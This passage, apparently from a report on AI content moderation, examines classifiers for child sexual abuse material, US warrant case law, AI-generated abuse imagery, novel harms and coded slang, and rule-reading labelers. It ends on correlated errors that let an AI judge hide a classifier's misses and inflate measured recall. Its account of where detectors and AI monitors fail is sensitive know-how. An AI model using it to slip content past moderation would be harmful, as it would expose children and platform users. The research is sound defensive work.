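Many of the unique files were new, though NCMEC may have labeled others in earlier years. NCMEC labeled more than 14.6 million files in 2025, or about 40,000 a day. The labels cover the type of content, the child's estimated age range, and details such as violence that help police decide which reports to open first. Hashes are also little help with conversations. Over 660,000 of Meta's reports in the last quarter of 2025 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult trying to arrange a meeting.

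Labelling a new image requires judging whether it is sexual in the legal sense and whether the person shown is under 18. A classifier that could do both reliably would spare analysts far more viewing than better matching would. Developers have tried several ways to build one, most of which involve little or no new viewing.

### Training inside a hotline

Gutfeter and colleagues worked on the first judgement. The Polish hotline's analysts had already sorted its images as part of their job, so reusing those labels exposed nobody to new material. But the analysts had to go back over 7,688 of the images to mark people and body parts. Of these, 64% were sexually explicit. The rest were harmless images that were hard to classify, almost half of which contained nudity or mild erotica.

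The researchers trained an image classifier on different combinations of data. They repeated each test ten times, holding back about a fifth of the hotline's images each time. The scores below measure how well the classifier labeled images as sexually explicit or not.

| Training images | Accuracy on hotline images | Accuracy on adult pornography test | Accuracy on everyday photos |
|---|---|---|---|
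| Hotline only | 89.6% | 74.5% | 98.4% |
| Adult and everyday, then hotline | 87.5% | 78.3% | 99.3% |
| More hotline images and everyday, then hotline | 90.2% | 75.9% | 99.2% |
| All of these | 90.2% | 81.1% | 99.2% |
| Adult and everyday only | 71.0% | 79.4% | – |

The last row is the most important because it represents a developer without access to illegal images. Accuracy fell by almost 19 percentage points. A program that labeled every image explicit would have scored 64%, and training on lawful images improved on that score by only about a quarter as much as training on the hotline's images did.

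A developer who could test only on lawful images would also have picked the wrong model. On the lawful test of adult pornography, the model trained without hotline images scored 79.4%, while the one trained only on them scored 74.5%. Gutfeter and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of data differ because definitions of sexual content vary and because the adult images were mostly video frames, including close-ups. Better lawful data might therefore narrow the gap, but a developer would still need the hotline to measure the change.

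The first version wrongly flagged people eating, close-ups of hands, and rooms with beds. Adding everyday photos to the training data removed errors of this kind, but the best models still flagged about 0.8% of everyday photos. These false flags would make up most of the flags on a platform where explicit images are rare.

The hotline's collection also includes few boys. Of the people analysts marked in the images, 45% were girls and 3% were boys. The researchers made sure every test included some boys, but they didn't publish a separate score for them. A classifier could do badly on boys with almost no effect on its overall accuracy, as with the selective labeler's drone clips. Such a failure could be serious, because abuse material that people make and sell commercially shows young boys more often than girls, according to the Internet Watch Foundation.

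### Looking for body parts

Gutfeter and colleagues also trained a detector to find genitals and the anal area. Its output is easier to interpret because researchers who can't look at an image can still learn which region led to the result. The detector correctly determined whether these body parts were visible in 86% of images. It sometimes mistook armpits, lips or fingers for them, especially in poor-quality photos.

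Even a perfect detector would make systematic errors if a platform used it alone. It would flag the roughly 9% of harmless images that showed these body parts, such as photos of children bathing or of nudist beaches. It would also miss about 12% of the images that analysts had classed as sexual activity, probably the worst category, because they did not show these body parts. By these figures it would still score about 93% on the whole collection, which is higher than the best classifier. Gutfeter and colleagues sensibly treat the detector as an addition to a classifier.

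### Combining adult-content and age models

Another approach uses two models that developers can train on lawful images, without any abuse images. One detects pornography and the other estimates age. The system flags an image if the first detects sexual content and the second detects a child.

A European project to build a police tool, 4NSEEK, adds a body-part detector and a file-name classifier to these two and combines the results into a score from 0 to 9. Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues (2020) adapted the project's pornography model from one by Yahoo and tested it in *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection*. On 6,000 images, half of them pornographic, the model was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The images came from an adult database, so the model's accuracy on real CSAM remains unknown and could easily be lower.

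The paper is mostly about speed, because police have limited time to search a seized drive before they must decide whether to hold a suspect. A good graphics card processed the 6,000 images in under a minute. A model that is right three times in four could help an officer decide which files to open first, but it would be a very poor source of labels.

The age model matters more than these tests suggest. Suppose a site hosts 10,000 lawful sexual images of adults and 10 of children. The pornography model recognises 90% of both. The age model recognises 90% of the children, misclassifies 2% of the adults as children, and makes its errors independently of the pornography model. Together they flag about 8 of the 10 images of children, along with 180 images of adults. Each false alarm could lead to a false report to the police. Nearly all of them come from the age model, so improving the pornography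 model would hardly help.

Judging age is hard because the legal line is 18 and people's appearance doesn't change sharply at that age. Human labelers have this problem too. Project VIC International, an organisation that supplies data for police work, gives one label to CSAM and another to material that is exploitative or in which the age is difficult to judge. In one of its collections, the second group was more than seven times as large as the first. Analysts sometimes know from an earlier investigation who the child is and when the abuse took place, which is information no age model has.

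### Reading file names instead

That collection contains no images. Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020), in *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, used it to train a classifier on file paths, which give the names of a file and the folders containing it. Researchers can legally hold a path because it isn't a record of a crime, and reading one is presumably much less distressing than opening the file. The labels still depended on someone assessing the material first.

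The collection held 1.01 million paths from 55,312 storage systems. No system's paths appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier couldn't score well just by learning one person's habits. Its recall and precision were both about 94%.

Pereira and colleagues then tested the model on harmless file paths collected from web pages. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 3% of Windows paths and 24% of Linux paths. The Linux rate is almost ten times the roughly 2.5% false positive rate implied by the model's results on the original collection. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cut the rates to 0.5% for Windows and 2% for Linux. They call the model deployment-ready partly because of the 0.5% rate, but they give no figure for recall at high thresholds and say only that it should be good.

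The 94% recall is also less impressive than it looks, because only 12% of the paths counted as positive had Project VIC's CSAM label. Most of the others were in the category for exploitative material and uncertain ages. The classifier could have missed half of the CSAM paths and still had the same recall. This is unlikely, since both groups of paths probably contain similar words, but a separate recall figure for CSAM would have settled the question. The method seems best suited to searching seized drives, where folder names are available, because uploads often reach a platform without them.

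### What nobody has published about newer models

None of these tests used a general-purpose model that takes images and text, like those that labeled violent videos and Bluesky posts. He and colleagues found that vision transformers, a newer design than the networks used in Poland, recognised pornography better than older networks did. Given the Polish results, the same may not be true of CSAM.

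Newer models might well do better at both judgements. They could also use a caption or a conversation as context, which a simple image classifier can't. But a company testing a commercial model would have to send the images to another company's servers, which could count as distribution, and the provider's filters might block the images. An authorised body could avoid both problems by running an open model on its own machines, and it already has the labels to score the model against.

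Thorn, a non-profit that develops child-safety technology, has a classifier that sorts images into CSAM, adult pornography and neutral images, according to Gutfeter and colleagues. A fair comparison would run this classifier, an open general-purpose model and an age-based system on the same hotline images. Without that comparison, there is no good basis for saying which labels best or how much worse it is than a human analyst.

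### When US law gives someone a reason to look

Even a very accurate classifier might not remove the need for human viewing, because a report can become evidence in a criminal case. US companies don't have to scan for CSAM, but once they know about it they must report it to NCMEC. Failing to report can bring fines of up to $850,000 for a first violation and $1 million for later ones, according to a brief to the Supreme Court by the Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability (2026). The reporting duty doesn't require an employee to view the file first. Google sometimes has a person confirm a match and sometimes sends the report automatically.

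In Johnson's case, Google's software sent 19 reports covering about 220 files, and NCMEC's computers passed them on. A detective was the first person to look at the files, and opened three or four of the videos without a warrant. Johnson argued that this was an unlawful search under the Fourth Amendment, which generally requires the police to get a warrant before intruding on someone's reasonable expectation of privacy.

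The government answered with the private-search doctrine. In a 1984 case, FedEx employees opened a package, and federal agents then examined it. The Supreme Court held that the agents needed no warrant because they could learn nothing that the private search hadn't already revealed. Prosecutors argue that the same reasoning applies to hash matching, because a Google employee once viewed the original file and the user's file matches it, so an officer who opens the user's file learns nothing new.

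Courts disagree about whether police may open a file without a warrant after matching software flags it as suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In *United States v. Maher*, the Second Circuit rejected the argument that they may, in a case where nobody at Google had looked at the user's own file. *Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Circuit Says in Widening Split* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the Fourth Circuit took the same view in March 2026 and compared cloud storage to a filing cabinet. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had accepted the argument two months earlier in the case of Michael Gasper, a Snapchat user. According to the text published by FindLaw, a detective at an earlier hearing in that case described the matching software PhotoDNA as a reliable way to identify suspected CSAM.

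| Court | Case | Warrant needed to open a matched file that no employee had viewed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | No |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | No |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | Yes |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | Yes |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court | *Gasper* (2026) | No |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (2026) | Yes |
| D.C. Circuit | *Johnson* (2026) | Undecided |

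The D.C. Circuit avoided the question. Google's tool can flag modified copies, so nobody could tell whether Johnson's files were identical to the ones an employee had seen, and the judges knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match. They upheld the conviction because the detective had later asked a magistrate for a warrant and relied in good faith on the magistrate's answer that he didn't need one.

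All of these cases concerned matches to known files. When an AI classifier flags a new file, the prosecution's position looks weaker because no employee has ever viewed a copy, so the reasoning that succeeded in the Fifth and Sixth Circuits would probably not apply. A company that wants the police to be able to open the files it reports without a warrant therefore has a reason to have an employee view them first.

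Police can ask for a warrant, which weakens this argument for keeping human reviewers. The detective's application to open Johnson's files left out everything he had learned by watching them, and the magistrate still found probable cause. A classifier with well-measured precision might also support a warrant, though a court could reasonably treat a prediction as weaker evidence than a match. An investigator will have to view at least some of the files anyway, so a moderator's review adds to the total exposure.

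The Fourth Amendment is also irrelevant to most reports. Only 9% of the reports NCMEC received in 2025 were US-based, and another 14% had an unknown origin. But 9% is about 2 million reports a year, and writing warrant applications for even a small share of them would take a lot of police time. A law that made these warrants quick to obtain would spare moderators more than a better classifier would, at least for this purpose.

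The U.S. Supreme Court may change all of this. Its docket for *Michael Joseph Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) shows that Gasper asked the Court in April to review his case. The question in a later petition, *Adam Blocker v. United States of America* (2026), is whether users consent to a police search when they accept terms of service that let a company review and disclose their files. If the Court decided they do, it would no longer matter whether an employee had looked. The Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability goes further, arguing that the fines effectively force companies to scan on the government's behalf. If the Court agreed, the automated scanning itself could need a warrant.

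### Reports that nobody can act on

Many machine-generated reports also contain too little information. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025. For more than 10% of those from companies, it couldn't work out where the offence had happened, so it didn't know which police force to send them to.

The largest case involved Amazon's AI division, which scanned data it had collected for training AI models and sent more than 1.1 million reports of possible CSAM. None had usable information about an offender or a victim. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting system, called the reports "inactionable" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Without knowing where a file came from, NCMEC couldn't get it removed or help the police look for the child. Amazon replied that it didn't have that information because of how it had sourced the material.

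Human review wouldn't have fixed this, because someone could have looked at all 1.1 million files and still not known which website they came from. The company could fix it by recording the source when it collects the data, which doesn't require anyone to view the files. Human checks could have removed false alarms, but better software may also do that. Amazon (2026) states that it has since substantially reduced its false positive rate and will include actionable details where it has them. NCMEC confirms that the division's reports improved in early 2026.

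People contribute more when they decide which reports are urgent. In 2025 NCMEC escalated over 53,000 reports that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger, about one in 400 of those it received. It found them through companies' warnings, internal alerts, and staff reading chats and looking at files. NCMEC doesn't publish how many came from each, so we can't tell how many a fully automated system would have missed. But missing even one could be terrible, and looking for urgent cases seems a much better use of an analyst's time than confirming a file that no police force can trace.

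### What analysts add when the images are AI-generated

AI-generated imagery makes matching less useful, because each generated image is a new file. It also raises the question of whether the abuse shown actually happened, which did not arise with matching. In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. The total included 3,443 videos, compared with 13 the year before.

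Its analysts grade the severity of each item under UK sentencing categories. They put 65% of the AI-generated videos in category A, the most severe, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos. A classifier that returned only "violating" or "not violating" could not have produced this finding about how offenders use the technology. A more detailed classifier could assign the categories, but someone would have to check that it graded the new material correctly.

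Analysts have difficulty telling whether an image is synthetic, because the obvious flaws of earlier years have mostly gone. They now record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so the true number is probably higher than 8,029. In some cases they know only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never took place. Recognising the child depends on years of experience with particular victims, which no outside developer could put into a training set.

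NCMEC's figures also suggest that people can identify AI-generated files that software misses. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labeled more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the files had marked just over 11,000. Part of this gap may exist because companies left the field blank, not because their software failed to detect the files. NCMEC's labels may also contain errors, since its staff often cannot find out how an image was made.

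Whether an image is real or synthetic hardly matters for removing it in the UK, because both kinds are illegal, but it can matter enormously for an investigation. If a labeler wrongly calls a photograph synthetic, the police may not look for a child who is still being abused. They may spend weeks searching for a child who doesn't exist if it wrongly calls a synthetic image real. The first error is much worse, so a model should be allowed to lower the priority of reports about images it labels synthetic only if it almost never makes that error. Nobody seems to have measured how often models or analysts make it.

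### Letting authorised bodies test models

Until recently, UK law also made it risky to test whether an image generator could produce CSAM, because the test itself could create an illegal image. The government has moved to let designated bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), run such tests on AI models. The IWF supports the change and has offered to audit models independently before and after release.

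The change is aimed at models that generate images, so it doesn't by itself provide a way to measure how well a model labels them. But the same kind of body could test both. A developer would give the hotline a labeler, the hotline would run it on images that analysts had already assessed, and only the scores would be shared outside, as in Poland. Analysts would need to recheck only the images where the model disagreed with them and a sample of the rest, in case both had made the same mistake. A platform would need separate scores for boys and girls, for each age group, and for real and AI-generated images. A hotline with few images of boys would need results from other hotlines, which it could get by sending them the model, so that no images would have to be moved.

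## Content of a kind the labeler has not seen

A hotline can score a labeler only on the kinds of images its analysts have already assessed. Platforms face the same limit, and what people post keeps changing. Novel harm is violating content of a kind that was rare or missing in the material the labeler learned from. A labeler may mark every example of it as acceptable, and this systematic error can go unnoticed because the test set probably lacks the same content.

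Content can be new in four ways, and a model's chances differ greatly between them.

| What is new | Example | Will a model labeler catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The item | Another video of a street beating | Usually, because it resembles what the model learned from |
| The form | AI-generated CSAM | Often, but less reliably until someone tests and adjusts the model |
| The code | An emoji with a hidden hateful meaning | Rarely from the symbol alone, but often once the model has examples of its use |
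| The category | A harm that no rule covers | Only by accident, because nothing instructs the model to flag it |

### Later posts

Nearly everything a labeler sees is a new item of a known kind, so a labeler must handle these to be useful. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small text classifier on older comments from the public Civil Comments collection. They set its threshold to catch 85% of the toxic comments in the older data, then ran it on comments from 2017, where it caught 84.5% of the toxic ones.

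The classifier did much worse when it was trained on one collection of toxic comments and tested on another, DynaHate, which people had written to be difficult for hate speech classifiers. Recall fell to 71.1%, and the published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 63% of the harmless posts. Some of this decline is probably due to DynaHate's deliberate difficulty and to different definitions of hate, rather than to the content being new to the classifier.

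Further training on 800 chosen examples raised recall to 87.8% on the 2017 comments and 85.2% on DynaHate. The improvement on the 2017 comments was real, since the false positive rate stayed at about 21%, but on DynaHate that rate rose to about 71%, so the classifier was partly flagging more of everything. Someone also had to label all 3,000 DynaHate comments in the pool first, because choosing the examples required knowing which comments were toxic.

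Xin and colleagues also tried seven measures meant to warn a platform when content has changed. Four need no human labels and track the overall wording, the classifier's uncertainty, its average score and the share of comments it flags. None of these gave a warning on the 2017 comments. The other three did, but they relied on people having marked attacks on identity groups or toxic comments. On DynaHate, the classifier's uncertainty and scores rose enough to give a warning without any labels. A platform may therefore be able to detect a large change without human labels, but it could miss a subtle one unless people keep labeling a sample.

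*HALTT* (2026) reports that studies consistently find sharp drops in performance when hate speech classifiers are tested on posts from a time far from their training data. The time gap may explain less of some of these drops than it seems to. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on labeling Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, even though its training data covered the whole period, running to October 2023.

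But hateful posts also became rarer in the sample, falling from about half to about 29%, judging by the scores of a model that never flagged anything. F1 falls when violations become rarer, even if the labeler is just as good. The published scores imply that GPT-4o's recall was about 81% in both years, while its false positive rate rose from roughly 31% to 36%. Its labeling therefore got somewhat worse, but much less than the F1 scores suggest.

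### New forms

AI-generated images are currently the most important new form of content. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested three moderation systems on them. OpenAI's system was right about 98.2% of the images it flagged as sexually explicit, but it caught only 30.4% of all the sexually explicit images. It caught 14.9% of the self-harm images. Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma caught 64.9% and 58.5% of the self-harm images, but only about 9–18% of their self-harm flags were correct.

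The researchers suspect the problem is partly that these systems learned mostly from real photographs. This is plausible, but the threshold may matter as much. They used 0.5 throughout, and a system with 98% precision could probably use a lower threshold and catch far more. An older benchmark, *UnsafeBench* (2024), compared real and AI-generated images and found that the image classifiers of the time did worse on the generated ones, which differed from the real ones in quality, style and layout.

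AI labelers can also do worse when content moves from text to images. *ProGuard* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama Guard models became notably worse at sorting unsafe content into categories when the content included an image. Still, a new form is probably the easiest kind of unfamiliar content to handle once a platform knows about it. The rule stays the same and the harm is still visible, so the platform mainly needs a test set in the new form.

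### New codes

A code is harder to label because nothing in the symbol reveals its meaning. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a comment the nonprofit submitted to the Oversight Board in October 2026, describes an Instagram post in which a juice box emoji stood for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". The post also showed an AI-generated Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, which a model could recognize, but the emoji on its own shows only a drink.

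Even harmless new words can change how a model labels a sentence. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage that meant the same thing. GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4% of them, and six of the 20 models changed more than 10% of their labels. Some of these changes may reflect ordinary sensitivity to wording, since a familiar synonym can also change a label.

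Models define slang much more accurately when they can see how people use it. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama 3.3 to define 300 terms from each of two extremist forums, one white supremacist and one misogynist, and had experts check the answers. For the misogynist forum, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the model saw only the term, and 90.3% when it also saw ten posts that used it. Wrong guesses can be serious. In one post, the model took a slang word for suicide to mean forming a romantic relationship.

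When models had to decide whether a word was extremist slang, the best F1 was 80.0% for the misogynist forum and 64.4% for the white supremacist one. Adding example posts made models catch more of the slang but also flag more ordinary words as slang. The misogynist forum was probably easier because its members build many new words from the same few parts.

Telling a model how people tend to make codes helps a little. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, gave models a description of the general mechanisms and tested them on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts. Accuracy was higher than with the best existing scheme by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 2.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

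Software can sometimes find coded words before any moderator does. To build their word lists, de Kock and colleagues first used a statistical method to pick out words with unusual patterns of use, 3,050 for each forum. Experts confirmed 1,401 of the words from the misogynist forum as slang, and 399 of those from the white supremacist forum. This worked because the researchers already knew which forums to search. On a general platform, the same method would presumably also pick out harmless slang, such as that of football fans or gardeners.

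### New categories

The better a labeler follows its instructions, the more reliably it will mark harmful content as permitted when no rule covers the harm. A model that flags the content anyway is applying its own standards, as models also do when they remove war footage that a platform allows.

Two studies seem to show that models can handle new categories. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) left toxic text out of a model's training, then introduced it as a new category with a definition and at most eight examples. The model's performance soon became stable. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) covered 12 kinds of illicit promotion, such as fraud and counterfeit goods. For most kinds, a model that had seen no examples of that kind detected it better after being shown examples of the others.

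These results are encouraging because they suggest that a model needs few examples. But the categories were new only within the experiment. The underlying language models had almost certainly been trained on a lot of text about toxicity and fraud, and the researchers had already decided that both were harmful. Labeling a harm that nobody has described yet would be a much harder test, and it is difficult to see how anyone could build such a test in advance.

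*ProGuard* asks a model to decide whether a risk fits any category on a list and, if it doesn't, to propose a name for a new one. A platform could use this to collect items that look harmful but break no rule, and have a person read a summary of them each week. The model would still have to recognize the items as harmful, so the approach should work better for a new kind of cruelty than for harmful content that looks innocent.

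### Labelers that read the rule

The strongest counterargument is that AI labelers no longer have to learn a harm from thousands of examples. Like CoPE, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard reads the written policy each time it labels something, so a platform can respond to a new harm by adding a paragraph to the policy. OpenAI makes this argument in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which recommends the model for emerging or evolving harms.

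Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on the same content under contradictory policies so that it couldn't succeed by learning what hateful content usually looks like. They then tested it on policies and content they had held back from training.

| Content | CoPE's F1 | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside test set | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
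| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

These are good scores for a model that runs on one consumer graphics card. But the held-back policies were stricter, looser or reworded versions of policies in harm areas that CoPE had trained on, so the test doesn't show how CoPE would do in a new area. CoPE was tested only on English text. Its makers also avoided policies that depend on an author's intentions, which leaves out much of what makes extremist content hard to label.

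gpt-oss-safeguard is text-only too. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger version had an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation test from 2022 and 79.3% on messages to a chatbot. When it had to apply several policies at once and get every one right, it succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

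*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran something close to the two-policy test suggested earlier for war footage. It used 265 images and varied the policy, so that the same image was allowed under some policies and blocked under others. The paper's own model, trained for this task, scored 86.3% on the family of policies it had trained on and 69.9% on unfamiliar ones, where guessing would score about 50%. On the unfamiliar policies, Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3%, GPT-5.4 68.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 53.5%. People scored 90%. The correct answers came from models' descriptions of the images, so all these scores are approximate, but the gap between Gemini and people is large enough to matter.

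Models have more trouble with complicated policies. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models 1,000 chatbot conversations, each with a policy of roughly 16 to 33 rules, and asked which rules each conversation broke. The hardest policies used invented concepts that no model could have seen before. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list of broken rules was right.

| Policy | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
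|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| With invented concepts as well | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

This scoring is very strict. GPT-5.5's other results imply that it misjudged only about 4% of individual rules at the easiest level and 7–8% at the hardest, and a platform that needs a single yes or no could tolerate many of these mistakes. Newer models would probably do better. The decline still matters because rules for new harms tend to be exceptions and conditions added to an existing policy. Giving gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time helped enormously, but the researchers had already worked out which exceptions belonged to which rule, and running the model once per rule costs more.

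Having a labeler reason before it answers does not reliably improve its labels. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a newer labeler that accepts custom policies and images. Reasoning raised its F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 on a policy for a game but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 on one for film. A platform should therefore test every policy edit instead of assuming that a clear paragraph will work.

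A platform that hasn't worked out its rule yet can show a model some past decisions instead, though someone has to make those decisions first. Majumdar and colleagues found that past decisions worked about as well as the written policy on random Bluesky posts but cost roughly three times as much. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the F1 was 0.59 using past decisions and 0.60 using the policy.

### Who saw the Grok requests first

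Willner gives an example of how fast a rule-reading labeler can respond to new content. xAI's chatbot Grok let people create sexualized images of real people from ordinary photographs. In January 2026, Willner used CoPE to build a labeler that detects requests for such images. The first solid draft took 30 minutes, and refining it took another 30. The labeler handles direct and euphemistic requests in several languages, and it is meant to ignore requests for pictures of fictional people.

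Sexual images made without consent are an old harm, but requests to make them by altering someone's photograph were new. On a platform that allows consensual nudity, a labeler shown only the finished image might have seen nothing wrong, because the violation was using a photograph of someone who hadn't consented. The request made this clear, but a labeler needed a rule about requests to recognize it.

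Willner doesn't say who first noticed the abuse, but it was already a public controversy when he built his labeler. He took the examples from X, where other users could presumably read them, so users or the people in the photographs probably noticed it first. An hour is much less than the months that retraining can take, but the abuse had already harmed its victims by the time he started.

The case does show how much exposure a platform can avoid afterwards. Willner had an AI agent find the examples, "since I didn't want to subject myself to them", and spent more time on this than on writing the policy. The labeler did well on these examples, but Willner hadn't tried it on a second set and expected somewhat lower accuracy there. Someone would also have to read the requests to tell whether the agent had missed a whole kind of request, and a proper test would still need a few hundred human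 labels.

Later policy edits also require more human viewing. When Pinterest changes a policy, its specialists relabel the existing gold set under the new version. If the gold set has 500 items, each major edit means another 500 views, many of violating content. Relabeling only the items the edit could affect would reduce that number, but someone would have to guess correctly which items those are.

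The rule-reading model may also never receive the new content. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its internal reasoning model reviews. If a small classifier doesn't recognize a new harm as relevant, even a perfect rule won't catch it. OpenAI tunes these classifiers for high recall, and it often launches products with stricter policies that it relaxes later. A deliberately broad rule can catch some harms that nobody has thought of, but it also produces more false positives. Broad rules suit CoPE poorly because CoPE's makers trained it on policies that different readers would apply in the same way.

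### Searching for unfamiliar items

A platform can look for content unlike anything its experts have labeled, rather than waiting for a scandal. Tian and colleagues describe how Pinterest does this with inverse-propensity sampling.

Pinterest first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. It then trains a second model to predict, from the embedding alone, whether an item is already in the gold set. This prediction is the item's propensity score, which is higher the more the item resembles what the experts have labeled. The system picks mostly low-scoring items for the next batch, the experts label them, and they join the gold set. Similar items then score higher in the next round, so the search moves on to other kinds of content.

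Suppose three candidates have scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05, and the chance of picking each is proportional to one divided by its score. The weights are then 1.25, 5 and 20, so the least familiar candidate has a 76% chance of being picked and the most familiar has about a 5% chance.

A targeted search can make rare content much easier to find. If a new kind of abuse makes up one item in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any. If the search makes such items 50 times as likely to appear, a sample of the same size would contain about five. Experts would still look at 10,000 items, but most would be harmless, so the work would be more tedious than distressing.

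Pinterest also uses the new items to check its model labeler. If the labeler does worse on the latest additions to the gold set than it did before, staff investigate and may rewrite its prompt. They also rerun the labeler on an old, fixed version of the gold set, where a change in scores would suggest a technical fault rather than new content.

Searching for posts that *resemble* known violations is a good way to find what a labeler has missed within a known kind of harm, but it leads away from anything really new. The unmoderated Bluesky posts that Majumdar and colleagues chose this way were about 13 times as likely to break the rules as random ones.

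Pinterest's method is weak because it finds only images with unusual embeddings. Most of these are harmless, such as pictures of a new craft or fashion, and the method can miss a new harm that looks ordinary. To track how well its gold set covers the platform, Pinterest divides all images into 256 broad clusters and counts how many have at least one image in the set. Because one image is enough to cover a whole cluster, even 100% coverage is little evidence that the experts have seen every kind of abuse.

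This search would probably skip a picture of the juice box. The picture resembles thousands of harmless pictures of drinks, some of which experts may already have labeled, so it would probably get a high score. Pinterest draws some of its candidates from user reports, but a report only puts an item into the pool, where the same scoring would make it less likely to be chosen. A platform should therefore set aside part of its experts' time for reports from people who know the groups that invent these codes, even when the reported image looks ordinary.

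## When models judge their own kind of mistake

If a classifier misses the coded meaning of a juice box emoji, a second model checking its work will probably miss it too, because both are likely to treat the emoji as only a drink. This tendency of two models to be wrong on the same items is called correlated error. It makes one model's approval of another's verdict weaker evidence than it appears, and it can affect a safety classifier's training, its measurement, and the choice of items to review.

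### The three loops

A classifier is more likely to repeat the mistakes of the language model that labeled its training data if it is built from a related model, perhaps a smaller one from the same company. Suppose the labeler marks clips of drone strikes as safe. An unrelated model might already treat these clips as similar to other gore, so a classifier built from it might flag some of them despite the wrong labels. A related model is more likely to have the same blind spot as the labeler. If it does, nothing it learned earlier counteracts the wrong labels, and the finished classifier lets the clips through.

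In the measurement loop, engineers run the classifier on a sample of posts, have a model label the same posts, and count the disagreements as the classifier's errors. If the classifier and the model both wrongly pass a drone clip, they agree, so the engineers never learn of the error.

The selection loop arises because the classifier scores every post but sends only the high-scoring ones for review. A drone clip that scores near zero stays up unchecked. It either stays out of the next training set or enters it as an example of safe content, so the next classifier learns nothing that would raise the clip's score. This can happen without any AI labeler, and even perfect human reviewers can't break the loop, because the clip never reaches them.

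The loops can also combine. If a classifier copied its labeler exactly and the same labeler then labeled its test set, its measured recall would be 100%, however many violations both missed.

### How shared misses inflate recall

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 violating items and the classifier misses 100 of them, so its true recall is 90%. The AI labeler used to measure recall also misses 100 items, 60 that the classifier missed and 40 that it caught. The labeler therefore marks 900 items as violating, of which the classifier caught 860 and missed 40. Measured recall is 860/900, or 95.6%, instead of 90%.

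Now suppose the labeler still misses 100 items, but its misses have nothing to do with the classifier's. It misses 10% of each group, which is 10 of the 100 and 90 of the 900. Measured recall is then 810/900, which is exactly 90%. In general, with true recall r, and a labeler that misses a share c of the items the classifier caught and a share d of those it missed:

measured recall = r(1 − c) / [r(1 − c) + (1 − r)(1 − d)]

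If c and d are equal, they cancel and leave r. A labeler that misses half of the violations in each group therefore still gives the right recall.

The table shows different levels of overlap between the two models' errors, with both models' recall held at 90%. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means both models miss exactly the same items.

| Violations both models miss | Error correlation | Measured recall | Classifier's misses that the labeler finds |
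|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 90.0% | 90 of 100 |
| 28 | 0.2 | 92.0% | 72 of 100 |
| 46 | 0.4 | 94.0% | 54 of 100 |
| 60 | 0.56 | 95.6% | 40 of 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 100% | 0 of 100 |

Testing the labeler alone on a gold set would not distinguish these cases, because the labeler misses 10% of violations in every row. Engineers would need to know how often it misses the violations that the classifier missed, and someone would have to find those violations first.

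The same overlap distorts estimates of how much abuse remains on a platform, which matters more now that Meta uses AI to help measure prevalence. If the error correlation is 0.56, the labeler finds 40 of the 100 violations still up. The usual correction divides that count by the labeler's overall recall of 90%, which gives an estimate of 44. If the misses were independent, the labeler would find 90 violations and the correction would give the true figure of 100.

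Independent misses leave measured recall correct only if the labeler raises no false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the 1,000 violating items come with 499,000 harmless ones. If the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of these, 499 harmless items count as violations. A classifier that independently flags 1% of harmless items would flag about five of them, and its measured recall would fall to 815/1,399, or 58%. An engineer would probably investigate recall that low, so these false alarms are less dangerous than shared misses, which make recall look high.

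### Whether models make the same mistakes

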